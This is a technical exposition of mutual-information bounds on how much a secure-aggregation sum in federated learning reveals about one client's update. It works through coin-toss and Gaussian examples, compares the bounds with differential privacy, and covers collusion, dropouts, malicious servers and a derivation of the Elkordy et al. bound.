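# Mutual-information bounds on what a released estimate reveals about one training participant

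## Background: shared training, released statistics and mutual information

In shared training, a mutual-information bound is an upper limit on how much an observer can learn, on average, about one participant's contribution from a statistic that combines the contributions of many. The statistic may be a sum, an average or an estimate computed from sums. The bound is measured in bits or nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and a bound of zero means the statistic is independent of that participant's contribution. Such bounds are useful when participants such as phones or hospitals hold private data and training cannot work without releasing something.

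Suppose three people each toss a fair coin in private and record 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and someone then publishes the total. If the total is 2, an observer knows that one of the three holds a 0, but not which one. If the total is 3, the observer knows that all three hold a 1. On average, the total reveals 0.311 bits of information about any one person's result, out of a possible 1 bit. We use this example again below because a reader can check every number in it by hand.

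### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants (clients) train one model together while each keeps its own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google for data such as the photos on a phone or the text that people type on it. Training goes in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long vector of parameters $\theta$. Each of these clients computes an update from its own data, meaning a vector of changes to the model, and sends it back. If client $i$ sends the update $X_i$ and $N$ clients with equal amounts of data take part, the server then sets

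$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i^{(t)},$$

where $t$ counts the rounds and $\eta$ is the step size. Where clients hold unequal amounts of data, the server weights each update by the client's share of the examples.

McMahan and colleagues describe two ways to compute an update. In FedSGD, the client sends the average gradient over all or a batch of its data, the direction in which the model's error on those data rises fastest. In FedAvg, the client takes many gradient steps locally before sending the result, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. Either way, the update is a function of the client's data and the current model, so it cannot contain more information than the data do.

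That limit can be high. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple language model with separate parameters for each word. The gradient for a word is zero unless the client's text contains it, so anyone who sees the update can tell exactly which words the user typed. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, cite several later attacks that reconstruct training data from a single client's update.

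### What secure aggregation hides

The server's formula depends only on the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that give the server this sum but withhold the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the simplest version. Every two clients agree on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. All arithmetic is modulo an integer large enough for the true sum to fit.

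Suppose three people hold the bits 1, 0 and 1. Their total can run from 0 to 3, so they work modulo 4. The first and second person agree on the mask 3, the first and third on 1, and the second and third on 2. The first person sends 1 + 3 + 1, which is 1 modulo 4. The second sends 0 − 3 + 2, which is 3, and the third sends 1 − 1 − 2, which is 2. The server adds 1, 3 and 2 and gets 6, or 2 modulo 4, which is the correct total. Each message by itself is a uniformly random number between 0 and 3. In the typed-words example, the server would learn that at least one client in the round had typed a given word, but not which one.

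If a phone loses its connection in the middle of a round, its masks no longer cancel. In the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), each client splits its secret key into shares and distributes them, so that enough survivors can rebuild the masks of a client that has dropped out. But if that client's message is only late, the server could receive it after the masks have been rebuilt and unmask it. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask. For any given client, the survivors help remove either the pairwise masks or the private one, but never both.

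Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, state the guarantee for a protocol of this kind as

$$I\big(X_1,\dots,X_N;\ V_T \,\big|\, S,\ (X_i)_{i\in T}\big) = 0.$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the client updates that arrived in time, $T$ is a set of clients who collude with the server, and $V_T$ is everything that the server and these clients hold or could receive, including late messages. $I$ is mutual information, and the quantities to the right of the bar are those the observer already has. An observer who knows the sum and the colluders' own updates learns nothing more about the updates from the rest of the traffic. The guarantee holds for any set of colluders up to a fixed size.

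Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, were the first to study this form of the problem, and they explain why a single round of messages is not enough. If the third of three clients might drop out, the server must be able to compute $X_1 + X_2$ from the first two messages alone. But then it can also compute $X_1 + X_2$ when all three messages arrive, and subtracting that from the total gives it $X_3$. The clients must therefore learn who remains before they send the information the server needs to compute the sum.

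This mutual information is exactly zero only if the masks are truly random. To save communication, the 2017 protocol uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch short random seeds into long masks. Bonawitz and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this protocol, that no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish the server's view from a simulation that uses only the sum and the colluders' inputs. An observer with unlimited computing power could search through the seeds. Elkordy and colleagues state the zero for secure aggregation protocols in general, which idealises the practical ones.

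Updates are also real numbers, and a mask cannot be drawn uniformly from all the real numbers. The usual remedy is to clip the updates and round them to integers. In *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Jaramillo-Velez, Rajput and colleagues (2025) avoid the rounding by wrapping scaled updates around a circle, where a uniform distribution does exist. However, their security theorem states that the mutual information between one client's update and all the masked updates is zero, without conditioning on anything. This is too strong, because the server can add up the masked updates and so learns exactly what the sum reveals about each client. If three clients' updates are independent fair coin tosses, the sum reveals 0.311 bits about each one.

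So the guarantee covers the messages but not the sum, which is revealed. If all clients but one collude, they can subtract their own updates from the sum and read the last one, and Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee is then empty. If fewer collude, the equation does not specify how much the sum reveals, and experience outside machine learning gives no reason to assume that it reveals little. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recall that genetic studies used to publish how frequent each gene variant was among their patients, assuming that such aggregates were harmless. It then turned out that someone who has a person's genome can, in theory, determine from the frequencies whether that person was among the patients. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust withdrew public access to the frequencies.

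Elkordy and colleagues frame the open question for federated learning as how to bound the mutual information between one client's data and the averages the server obtains over all rounds of training. Their single-round bound, which shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of clients grows, is the starting point for the bounds that follow.

### The information quantities

The definitions are standard, and most of them appear in the first two chapters of Polyanskiy and Wu's *Lecture Notes*. Base-2 logarithms give values in bits, and natural logarithms give values in nats.

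Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The total $S$ of three tosses is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is 1.811 bits. The conditional entropy $H(S\mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $S$ that remains once the first person's bit, $X_1$, is known. Here it equals the entropy of the sum of the other two tosses, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so $H(S\mid X_1)$ is 1.5 bits.

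Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from seeing another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The two forms are always equal, and the second is often easier to compute. For the first person's bit and the published total, it gives 1.811 − 1.5 = 0.311 bits. When $X$ is a client's secret and $Y$ is the release, the mutual information is the leakage.

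Differential entropy is the counterpart for a continuous quantity with probability density $f$:

$$h(X) = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx.$$

Unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, differential entropy can be negative and depends on the units of measurement. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 has a differential entropy of −1 bit, and changing units from metres to millimetres adds about 10 bits. A single differential entropy is therefore not an amount of information. The difference $h(Y) - h(Y\mid X)$ is one, because the effect of the units cancels, and it equals the mutual information, as in the discrete case. If the server saw one client's real-valued update alone and to unlimited precision, the leakage would be infinite, since such a number can carry any amount of information. When the server sees only a sum of updates, the random variation in the other clients' updates makes the leakage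 finite, so a bound on the leakage has to measure that variation.

Conditional mutual information is what $Y$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already knows $Z$:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z).$$

An observer who knows the second person's bit learns 0.5 bits about the first person's bit from the total, and one who knows both other bits learns the full 1 bit. The leakage therefore depends on what the observer already knows as well as on the release, and a figure that leaves out collusion can be too low by a factor of three even in this small case.

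The chain rule says how information adds up over several releases:

$$I(X;Y_1,Y_2) = I(X;Y_1) + I(X;Y_2\mid Y_1).$$

The second term has to be conditional. Suppose someone publishes the total for all three people and then a second total that omits the first person. The second total is independent of the first person's toss, so it leaks nothing about that person on its own. But subtracting it from the first total reveals the toss, so the conditional term is the remaining 0.689 bits. Adding up the leakage of each release taken alone would miss those bits. Dwork and Roth describe the same attack on a medical database, where the attacker asks how many patients have the sickle cell trait and then how many patients not named X have it.

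The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a release can add information about the secret. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Publishing only whether heads were in the majority, instead of the total, reduces the leakage about each person from 0.311 bits to 0.189. The inequality also implies that a bound on the leakage from the sum covers anything the server computes from that sum. Since a client's data affect the sum only through its update, a bound on the leakage about the update is also a bound on the leakage about the data.

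### Average and worst case

Mutual information is an average over all possible outcomes, and none of the totals an observer can see reveals exactly 0.311 bits.

| Total | Probability | Chance that a given person holds a 1 | Bits learned about that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |

Three times out of four, the observer ends up with odds of only two to one about each person. The rest of the time, the total is 0 or 3, which exposes all three people completely. That quarter of the cases accounts for four fifths of the average leakage. Adding people makes unanimous totals rarer, but they still expose everyone completely. With 20 people, the average leakage about each person is only about 0.037 bits, and a unanimous total occurs on average once in 524,288 trials.

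Whether a method that compromises "just a few" participants is good enough is partly a question of values. Dwork and Roth grant that the argument for accepting such a method has some merit, as a weighing of benefits against harms, but object that the few may be outliers, for whom privacy can matter most. In federated learning, an outlier would be a client whose update looks unlike everyone else's, and leakage about that client can be high even when the average over all clients is low.

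Differential privacy (DP) is the usual choice for those who reject the argument. It is a property of the randomised procedure $M$ that produces the release. Ünsal and Önen (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*, give the definition in its common form: $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in A] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A] + \delta$$

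for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and every set $A$ of possible outputs. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.105. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes that break this rule.

The promise of differential privacy (DP) is that taking part will make almost no difference to what happens to a person, whatever else the observer knows. This promise does not cover what the data reveal about people in general. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premium would have risen without her record in the study, so under DP the increase is not a harm from taking part. Mutual information includes everything the release reveals about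 her, including what can be inferred from findings about people in general.

Releasing the exact total of three bits is not differentially private. If the bits are 1, 1 and 1, the total is certain to be 3, but if one of them is changed to 0, a total of 3 is impossible. The DP inequality then holds for finite $\epsilon$ only with $\delta = 1$, which gives no privacy guarantee. Dwork concludes more generally that, for DP with $\delta = 0$, an output with probability zero on one dataset must have probability zero on every other. The figure of 0.311 bits is still correct, because it is calculated from the randomness of the three people's coin tosses, whereas DP treats their bits as fixed and counts only randomness added by the procedure itself. A mutual-information bound of this kind therefore depends on an assumption about the data and fails if that assumption is wrong. A stricter variant, mutual-information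 differential privacy (MI-DP), limits the leakage about one entry given all the others, for every possible distribution of the data. By this measure, the exact total leaks the full 1 bit.

Adding randomness to each person's report reduces the leakage. Suppose each person reports the true bit with probability 3/4 and the opposite bit with probability 1/4, and only the total of the reports is published. One person's bit now changes the probability of any total by a factor of at most 3, so the release satisfies DP with $\epsilon = \ln 3$, about 1.1, and $\delta = 0$. The average leakage about each person falls from 0.311 to 0.062 bits. The worst-case leakage also falls. When the published total is 3, an observer who knows nobody's bit can be only 75% confident that a given person tossed heads. The noise also reduces accuracy. The natural estimate of the true total from the noisy one has a standard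 deviation of 1.5, while the true total ranges only from 0 to 3.

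## State the claim: which secret, which release, which observer

The total of three fair coin tosses reveals 0.311, 0.5 or 1 bit about one person's toss, depending on whether the observer knows none, one or both of the other tosses. A claim that "the leakage is at most $b$ bits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the secret, the full release, what the observer already knows, and the prior, meaning the distribution of the secret before anyone sees the release.

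### Four leakage quantities

Let $D_i$ be client $i$'s dataset, $X_i$ its update and $Y$ the release. Some definitions treat all participants' data as one database with entries $E_1,\dots,E_n$, where an entry can be a single record or everything one client holds. $E_{-i}$ stands for all entries except $E_i$. The table gives four candidate quantities and their values in bits for the total of three tosses, first with fair coins and then with coins that land heads 10% of the time.

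| Quantity | Meaning | Fair coins | 10% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(X_i;Y)$ | Leakage about a client's update | 0.311 | 0.221 |
| $I(D_i;Y)$ | Leakage about a client's dataset | 0.311 | 0.221 |
| $I(E_i;Y\mid E_{-i})$ | Leakage about an entry to someone who knows all the others | 1 | 0.469 |
| $\sup_{i,P} I(E_i;Y\mid E_{-i})$ | The same, for the worst entry and the worst data distribution $P$ | 1 | 1 |

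Each person's data here is one bit, and the update is that same bit, so leakage about the update equals leakage about the dataset.

A cap on the quantity in the last row is MI-DP. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, maximise over all distributions so that the result depends only on the procedure that produces the release. They note that fixing one distribution, such as independent entries, would have made the guarantee much weaker. (In strength, MI-DP lies between DP with $\delta = 0$ and DP with a positive $\delta$.)

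A fixed prior can also make the leakage look small when the release is harmful. Suppose the release states whether a client has a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The mutual information is only 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always no, yet the release exposes everyone who has the disease. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) gives a general example in which the output is uniform for every value of the secret except one. As that value becomes rarer, the mutual information tends to zero, while the DP parameter $\epsilon$ stays the same and can be arbitrarily large. One remedy is to report the capacity, which is the maximum of the mutual information over all priors and equals 1 bit in the disease example.

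The prior matters for outliers too. Elkordy and colleagues define leakage as the maximum over all clients, but they assume that every client draws its data from the same distribution. All clients therefore have the same leakage, so taking the maximum gives no added protection to the most unusual one.

### Which quantity bounds which

Extending a bound for updates to datasets relies on $I(D_i;Y) \le I(X_i;Y)$, which requires that the release $Y$ depend on the client's dataset $D_i$ only through the client's update $X_i$. This holds in the setting of Elkordy and colleagues because the clients' data are independent given the current model.

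The step can fail when clients hold some of the same data. Suppose one client holds two independent fair bits and sends the first as its update, while a second client holds a copy of the second bit and sends it. The sum of the two updates reveals 0.5 bits about the first client's update but 1.5 bits about its dataset. Two hospitals' datasets can overlap in a similar way if both treated the same patient.

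To compare the leakage about an entry with and without knowledge of the others, apply the chain rule in both orders:

$$I(E_i;E_{-i}) + I(E_i;Y\mid E_{-i}) = I(E_i;Y) + I(E_i;E_{-i}\mid Y).$$

If the entries are independent, the first term is zero. The last term is never negative, so

$$I(E_i;Y) \le I(E_i;Y\mid E_{-i}).$$

When the entries are independent, knowing the other entries can only raise the leakage, as it does with the coin tosses. The same argument applies to an observer who knows only some of the other entries, so an MI-DP cap covers all of these observers.

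Conditional leakage cannot be capped for an exact sum of real-valued updates, because it is infinite once an observer can subtract all the other updates. A bound that relies on masking alone (the random variation of the other clients' updates) has to limit $I(X_i;Y)$ or $I(D_i;Y)$ under a stated prior.

### Correlated entries

If the entries are correlated, $I(E_i;E_{-i})$ is positive and the conditional leakage can be the smaller of the two. Cuff and Yu give an extreme case. A database has $n$ binary entries, and its curator publishes their mean plus Laplace noise with scale $1/(n\epsilon)$. This release satisfies DP with parameter $\epsilon$ and $\delta = 0$. Suppose all the entries are copies of a single fair coin toss, so the true mean is either 0 or 1.

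With $n = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise scale is 0.1. An observer who guesses "all ones" whenever the published mean exceeds 1/2 is wrong with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-5}$, or about 0.3%, so the release reveals at least 0.967 bits about every entry. The conditional leakage is zero because anyone who knows the other 99 entries already knows the last one. With independent entries, the same procedure would reveal at most 0.144 bits about each.

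Whether the zero is reassuring depends on the claim. Cuff and Yu consider the conditional quantity well suited to recruiting survey participants, since a person can withhold an answer but cannot control what other people's answers reveal. But it does not support the claim that the server cannot learn what is on someone's phone. If two partners' phones hold the same conversation, conditioning on one phone's data excludes whatever the release reveals about that conversation on the other phone.

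Some definitions are stricter. Bayesian differential privacy, in Cuff and Yu's mutual-information version, caps $I(E_i;Y\mid E_K)$ for every set $K$ of other entries that an observer might know, including the empty set. For the database of copies, the leakage would far exceed a cap of 0.1 nats. But this definition again requires a prior, unless one maximises over all priors. "Free-lunch" privacy caps the leakage about the whole database under every distribution, but Cuff and Yu point out that the release can then carry almost no useful information.

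### Records, clients and people

A cap on the leakage about a client's dataset also applies to each record in it, since a record is part of the dataset, but the cap is no smaller for a single record. If a phone holds 500 messages and the release reveals at most 5 bits about all of them together, one message could account for all 5 bits. Dividing by 500 would at best give a figure for the average message.

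Extending a bound from records to clients is harder. If a client's $k$ records are independent of one another and of everyone else's, and the conditional leakage about each is at most $c$ bits, the chain rule bounds the leakage about the client by $kc$ bits. But records from one person are rarely independent, and Cuff and Yu show that without independence this bound can fail completely.

Their example has two entries. With a small probability, say 0.01, the procedure publishes the entries' common value if they are equal, or the fact that they differ if they are not. The rest of the time it publishes a blank. Someone who knows one entry can learn only whether the other matches it, so the conditional leakage about either entry is at most 0.01 bits. But if both entries are always the same random 64-bit number, the release reveals 0.64 bits about the pair. If they are always the same real number,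 drawn from a continuous distribution, it reveals infinitely many bits. Cuff and Yu also prove a general limit for groups of entries with finitely many possible values, but it is loose, allowing about 32 bits in the 64-bit case.

A DP guarantee weakens but still holds when one person accounts for several of the protected units. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives the example of a person with two accounts under an account-level guarantee, whose effective $\epsilon$ might rise from 1.0 to 2.0 but would not become infinite. A record-level mutual-information bound does not extend to several records in this way, so anyone who wants a client-level claim should derive it for clients directly.

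The choice of unit also affects how much noise is needed, and it can greatly change the protection that a given privacy parameter offers. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide to differential privacy, uses a dataset of taxi trips as an example. A guarantee for single trips hides whether any one trip took place but may reveal roughly how many trips a passenger took. If nobody takes more than ten trips, the trip-level guarantee needs only a tenth of the noise of a person-level guarantee with the same privacy parameter.

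Even a client-level guarantee may not protect a whole person, because someone with a phone and a tablet counts as two clients. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what a privacy label for DP should contain, one expert expected a label to make companies state that their "user-level" guarantee is actually device-level.

### The full release

The release must include everything the observer receives. *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (Ji, Maag and colleagues, 2024) writes the leakage as $I(A;G_i)$, where $G_i$ is one participant's gradient and $A$ is everything the adversary observes. It compares training through a central server with training in which participants exchange gradients with their neighbours, each with and without secure aggregation. For independent Gaussian gradients, leakage is highest when the adversary sees every gradient separately and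 lowest when it sees only the average over everyone. The decentralised versions fall in between, or tie if every participant is connected to every other.

Their decentralised figures may be too low, though. They describe the averaging between neighbours as repeated exchanges, but their formula counts only one. Each further exchange can give a participant another weighted sum of the same gradients. Similarly, in training with a server, the release is the sequence of sums from all rounds.

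Protective measures can add to the release. Secure aggregation exposes a client's value for any element where only that client's update is non-zero. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, therefore hide every element of the sum to which fewer than $t$ clients contribute a non-zero value. To allow this count, each client tells the server which of its elements are non-zero. In the typed-words example, those positions would amount to a list of the client's words, although Suimon and colleagues judge that revealing them poses little threat. A bound that covers only the sum would not include what the positions reveal.

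### Colluding clients and dropouts

Elkordy and colleagues handle dropout and collusion by changing the number of clients in the bound. A client that drops out affects the sum as if it had sent an update of zero, and the server can subtract a colluding client's update. The remaining sum covers only the honest clients that finished the round, so their number, $m$, replaces $N$.

If these clients' updates are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, the sum reveals

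$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{m}{m-1}$$

bits about each update for every independent direction in which the updates vary. With 100 honest phones, this is 0.007 bits. If 10 phones drop out and another 50 collude with the server, 40 remain and the figure rises to 0.018. With two it is 0.5, and with one it is infinite.

A claim should therefore use the smallest $m$ that its conditions allow, not the number of clients invited. It must also assume no more colluders than the protocol allows, a limit that Elkordy and colleagues report is often half of the clients.

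Ji and colleagues make the same adjustment for a single corrupt participant who knows its own gradient, so that $n$ participants become $n-1$. Their printed result has an extra factor of $2\pi e$ inside the logarithm, which should have cancelled when they subtracted one Gaussian entropy from another. With that factor, the leakage would exceed 2 bits per dimension for any number of participants. The correct value is $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n-1}{n-2}$, or 0.085 bits per dimension for ten participants.

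### Servers that do not follow the protocol

The bound of Elkordy and colleagues assumes an honest-but-curious server. This server follows the protocol and does not alter the model to make an attack easier, but it stores and analyses everything it receives, possibly together with colluding clients.

This assumption is essential because clients compute their updates from the model the server sends them. A server that alters the model can change the distribution of the updates, including the variation that was supposed to mask each one. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can recover an individual update this way, even if secure aggregation works perfectly and however many clients take part. The bound doesn't apply in that case because its assumption about the updates is false.

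A malicious server can also reduce $m$. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) considers servers that deliberately drop honest clients or send inconsistent participant lists, as well as adversaries that simulate users. The protocol in *PRoVeFL* (2026) aims to withstand servers that discard updates or return incorrect models, but it uses at least two servers and requires one of them to be honest.

Clients can check the model, for instance by comparing the copies they received. Suimon and colleagues note that this comparison misses an altered model that the server sends to everyone. It also cannot work where clients receive different models by design, as in personalised training. A mutual-information bound for a malicious server would need a limit on which models the server can send and a proof that the honest updates still vary enough under every allowed model.

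### A form of words

A complete claim can take this form: "If [prior], then [full release] reveals on average at most $b$ bits about [secret] to an observer who [behaviour] and already knows [prior knowledge], provided that at least $m$ honest clients finish." Filled in for one round of training with 100 phones, it might read:

> Given the current model, the phones' updates are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution that varies in 1,000 independent directions. The server follows the protocol, knows the current model and this distribution, and colludes with at most 50 phones. At least 90 of the 100 phones finish the round. Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of their updates. This sum then reveals on average at most 18.3 bits about the update of any one honest phone.

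Because the phones' data are independent, the 18.3-bit figure also applies to everything stored on that phone, and so to any single record. It does not apply to an owner who has a second phone in the same round. The number of phones that finish matters as much as the Gaussian assumption. If only 52 phones finish and 50 of them collude, the same formula gives 500 bits.

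## Derive the bound for a single sum of updates

The figure of 18.3 bits for 40 phones assumes that the phones' updates are exactly Gaussian. Real updates are not, but each is an average over a batch of examples, and the server sees only the sum over all clients, so this sum is often close to Gaussian. Elkordy and colleagues use this fact to bound the leakage in one round of FedSGD. If $N$ clients each average the gradients of $B$ examples, the sum $S$ reveals at most

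$$I(X_i;S)\;\le\;\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}\;+\;\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}$$

nats about client $i$'s update $X_i$. The effective dimension $d^*$ is the rank of the gradients' covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. $C$ is a constant that depends on the shape of their distribution.

The masking term, $\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$, measures how well the random variation in $N-1$ updates hides one more update of the same kind. The correction term, $Cd^*/((N-1)B)$, allows for the other clients' sum being less random than a Gaussian with the same covariance. As before, $N$ counts only honest clients that finish the round.

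### The derivation

The server has the current model, so every quantity below is conditional on it. Per-example gradients are independent draws from one distribution, within and across clients.

If $d^*$ is smaller than the number of parameters, some coordinates of the gradient are fixed linear functions of the others. The full vector then has no density, and its differential entropy is minus infinity. The proof therefore keeps only $d^*$ coordinates whose covariance matrix $K$ is invertible. These coordinates determine the rest, so no information is lost.

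Write $S_N$ for the sum of all $N$ updates and $S_{N-1}$ for the sum without client $i$. By definition, the leakage is $h(S_N)-h(S_N\mid X_i)$. Someone who knows $X_i$ can subtract it from the total, which leaves the other clients' sum. Subtracting a known vector does not change differential entropy, and the other updates are independent of $X_i$, so

$$I(X_i;S_N)=h(S_N)-h(S_{N-1}).$$

The leakage is thus the entropy that one more client adds to the sum.

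The next step separates the spread of the sum from its shape. A sum of $M$ updates has covariance $\frac{M}{B}K$. Let $T_M$ be the same sum after whitening, which means shifting and rescaling it to have mean zero and the identity matrix as its covariance. Then

$$h(S_M)=h(T_M)+\tfrac12\log\det K+\tfrac{d^*}{2}\log\tfrac{M}{B}.$$

Subtracting this equation for $M=N-1$ from the one for $M=N$ cancels both $K$ and $B$ outside the whitened entropies:

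$$I(X_i;S_N)=\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}+h(T_N)-h(T_{N-1}).$$

This equation is still exact. To turn it into a bound, the proof needs an upper limit on $h(T_N)$ and a lower limit on $h(T_{N-1})$.

The upper limit is a standard fact: among all distributions in $d^*$ dimensions with identity covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, $\frac{d^*}{2}\log(2\pi e)$.

For the lower limit, define the entropy deficit $\Delta_M=\frac{d^*}{2}\log(2\pi e)-h(T_M)$, which is the amount by which the whitened sum falls short of the Gaussian maximum. The ordinary central limit theorem is too weak to control it. A sum of coin tosses approaches a Gaussian in the ordinary sense, but it never has a density, so its deficit is always infinite. Entropic central limit theorems give conditions under which the deficit itself tends to zero. Since $T_{N-1}$ combines $(N-1)B$ independent gradients, the versions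 that Elkordy and colleagues use give

$$\Delta_{N-1}\le\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B}.$$

Substituting both limits into the exact equation gives the theorem. In the published proof, one line omits the entropy of the other clients' sum and a later line omits a factor of ½. Both reappear in the following step, and the result is correct.

The batch size appears only in the correction term. Averaging over a larger batch shrinks the variation in a client's update and the variation that hides the update by the same factor. For Gaussian updates, a larger batch therefore does not reduce leakage about the update, although Elkordy and colleagues list lower leakage from larger batches as a consequence of their theorem.

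### The Gaussian case is exact

If the updates are independent draws from the same Gaussian, $T_N$ and $T_{N-1}$ are both standard Gaussians, so their entropies cancel and the masking term equals the leakage exactly.

| Clients $N$ | Nats per dimension | Nats at $d^*=1{,}000$ | Bits at $d^*=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3466 | 346.6 | 500.0 |
| 10 | 0.0527 | 52.7 | 76.0 |
| 20 | 0.0256 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
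| 100 | 0.0050 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

For large $N$ the leakage is close to $d^*/(2N)$ nats. These figures are for one round, and the total grows as training continues.

Non-Gaussian updates leak more than Gaussian ones. Madiman and Barron's *Generalized Entropy Power Inequalities and Monotonicity Properties of Information* gives a simple proof that the entropy of a normalised sum of independent, identically distributed variables never falls as the number of variables grows, and stays the same only if they are Gaussian. Where the whitened coordinates are independent, this applies to each of them, so $h(T_N)\ge h(T_{N-1})$. The masking term is then a lower bound on the leakage, and reporting it alone for non-Gaussian updates understates the leakage.

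The error can be small when there are many clients. Suppose each client sends a single number drawn from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed. With 20 clients, the exact leakage is 0.0265 nats, compared with 0.0256 nats if the numbers were Gaussian. With two clients, it is 0.577 nats, compared with 0.347.

The theorem is less precise than this comparison suggests because its proof replaces $h(T_N)$ with the Gaussian maximum, which ignores the deficit of the full sum. In the exponential example with 20 clients, the bound is still 0.043 nats when we use the exact deficit of the other 19.

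### Independence between clients

If clients' updates are correlated, the equation $I(X_i;S_N)=h(S_N)-h(S_{N-1})$ fails, and the bound no longer applies. Suppose 100 clients send Gaussian numbers with equal variance and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. The sum then reveals 0.058 nats about each number, more than eleven times the figure in the table. Adding clients barely reduces this leakage, which never falls below 0.053 nats. This correlation could arise if many people type about the same news event on the same day.

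Correlation within a client is less serious. One person's messages resemble each other, so a batch of 32 may contain much less variety than 32 independent examples. The proof still works if we treat each client's whole update as a single draw, as long as different clients are still independent and identically distributed. The masking term is unchanged, but the factor $B$ disappears from the correction term.

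The same change covers FedAvg, where a client's update is not an average of independent gradients. Here $d^*$ is the rank of the updates' covariance matrix, and the conditions on shape also apply to the updates.

### Identical distributions

The theorem also requires all clients' data to come from the same distribution. Elkordy and colleagues note that entropic central limit theorems exist for independent clients with different distributions, but that using one would make the bound depend on the moments of all $N$ distributions in a complicated way. *Berry-Esseen bounds in the entropic central limit theorem* (Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, 2011) proves such a theorem for one-dimensional variables. Its error shrinks as clients are added only if no small group of them dominates the sum.

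However, this repairs only the correction term. The masking term changes as well, because it compares one client's variation with everyone else's. For independent Gaussian numbers with variances $v_1,\dots,v_N$, the leakage about client $i$ is

$$\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\ne i}v_j}\right).$$

If the updates of 99 clients have variance 1 and one client's has variance 100, the sum reveals 0.349 nats about the unusual client, 70 times the figure for 100 identical clients. It reveals 0.0025 nats about each of the others. If a client's update varies in a direction where no other client's does, the leakage about that client is infinite.

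So the published formula does not hold for a client whose updates vary more than other clients' do, though it may overstate the leakage about everyone else. These errors do not cancel when averaged over all clients. For one-dimensional updates, a version of Madiman and Barron's result for variables with different distributions implies that the average leakage is at least $\frac12\log\frac{N}{N-1}$. In this example, the average is 0.0060 nats, compared with 0.0050 for identical clients.

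### Density and smoothness

An entropic central limit theorem is useful only if the updates have a density. Bobkov and colleagues point out that entropic distance is useless when all the variables are discrete. Elkordy and colleagues' theorem doesn't list the density condition in its first case, but its constant is infinite without it.

Suppose each of 20 clients sends one of the 1,000 numbers 1, 21, 21², ..., 21⁹⁹⁹, all equally likely. Written in base 21, the total shows how many clients sent each number. The server therefore learns which 20 numbers the clients sent but not who sent which, so its uncertainty about a client falls from 10.0 bits to at most 4.3. The total leaks at least 5.6 bits about that client, compared with 0.037 bits from the masking term.

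Digital data can take only finitely many values, so updates in practice are always discrete. Treating them as continuous is reasonable only if many different combinations of the other clients' data lead to sums that the server cannot tell apart at the precision it receives. This condition needs checking when the model is large and there are few clients.

Elkordy and colleagues justify their assumptions about the gradients by citing models of training noise that require a smooth loss function, a requirement they acknowledge excludes deep networks with ReLU units or max-pooling. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and the gradient for every weight leading into it is then exactly zero. Because this happens with positive probability, the gradient has no density.

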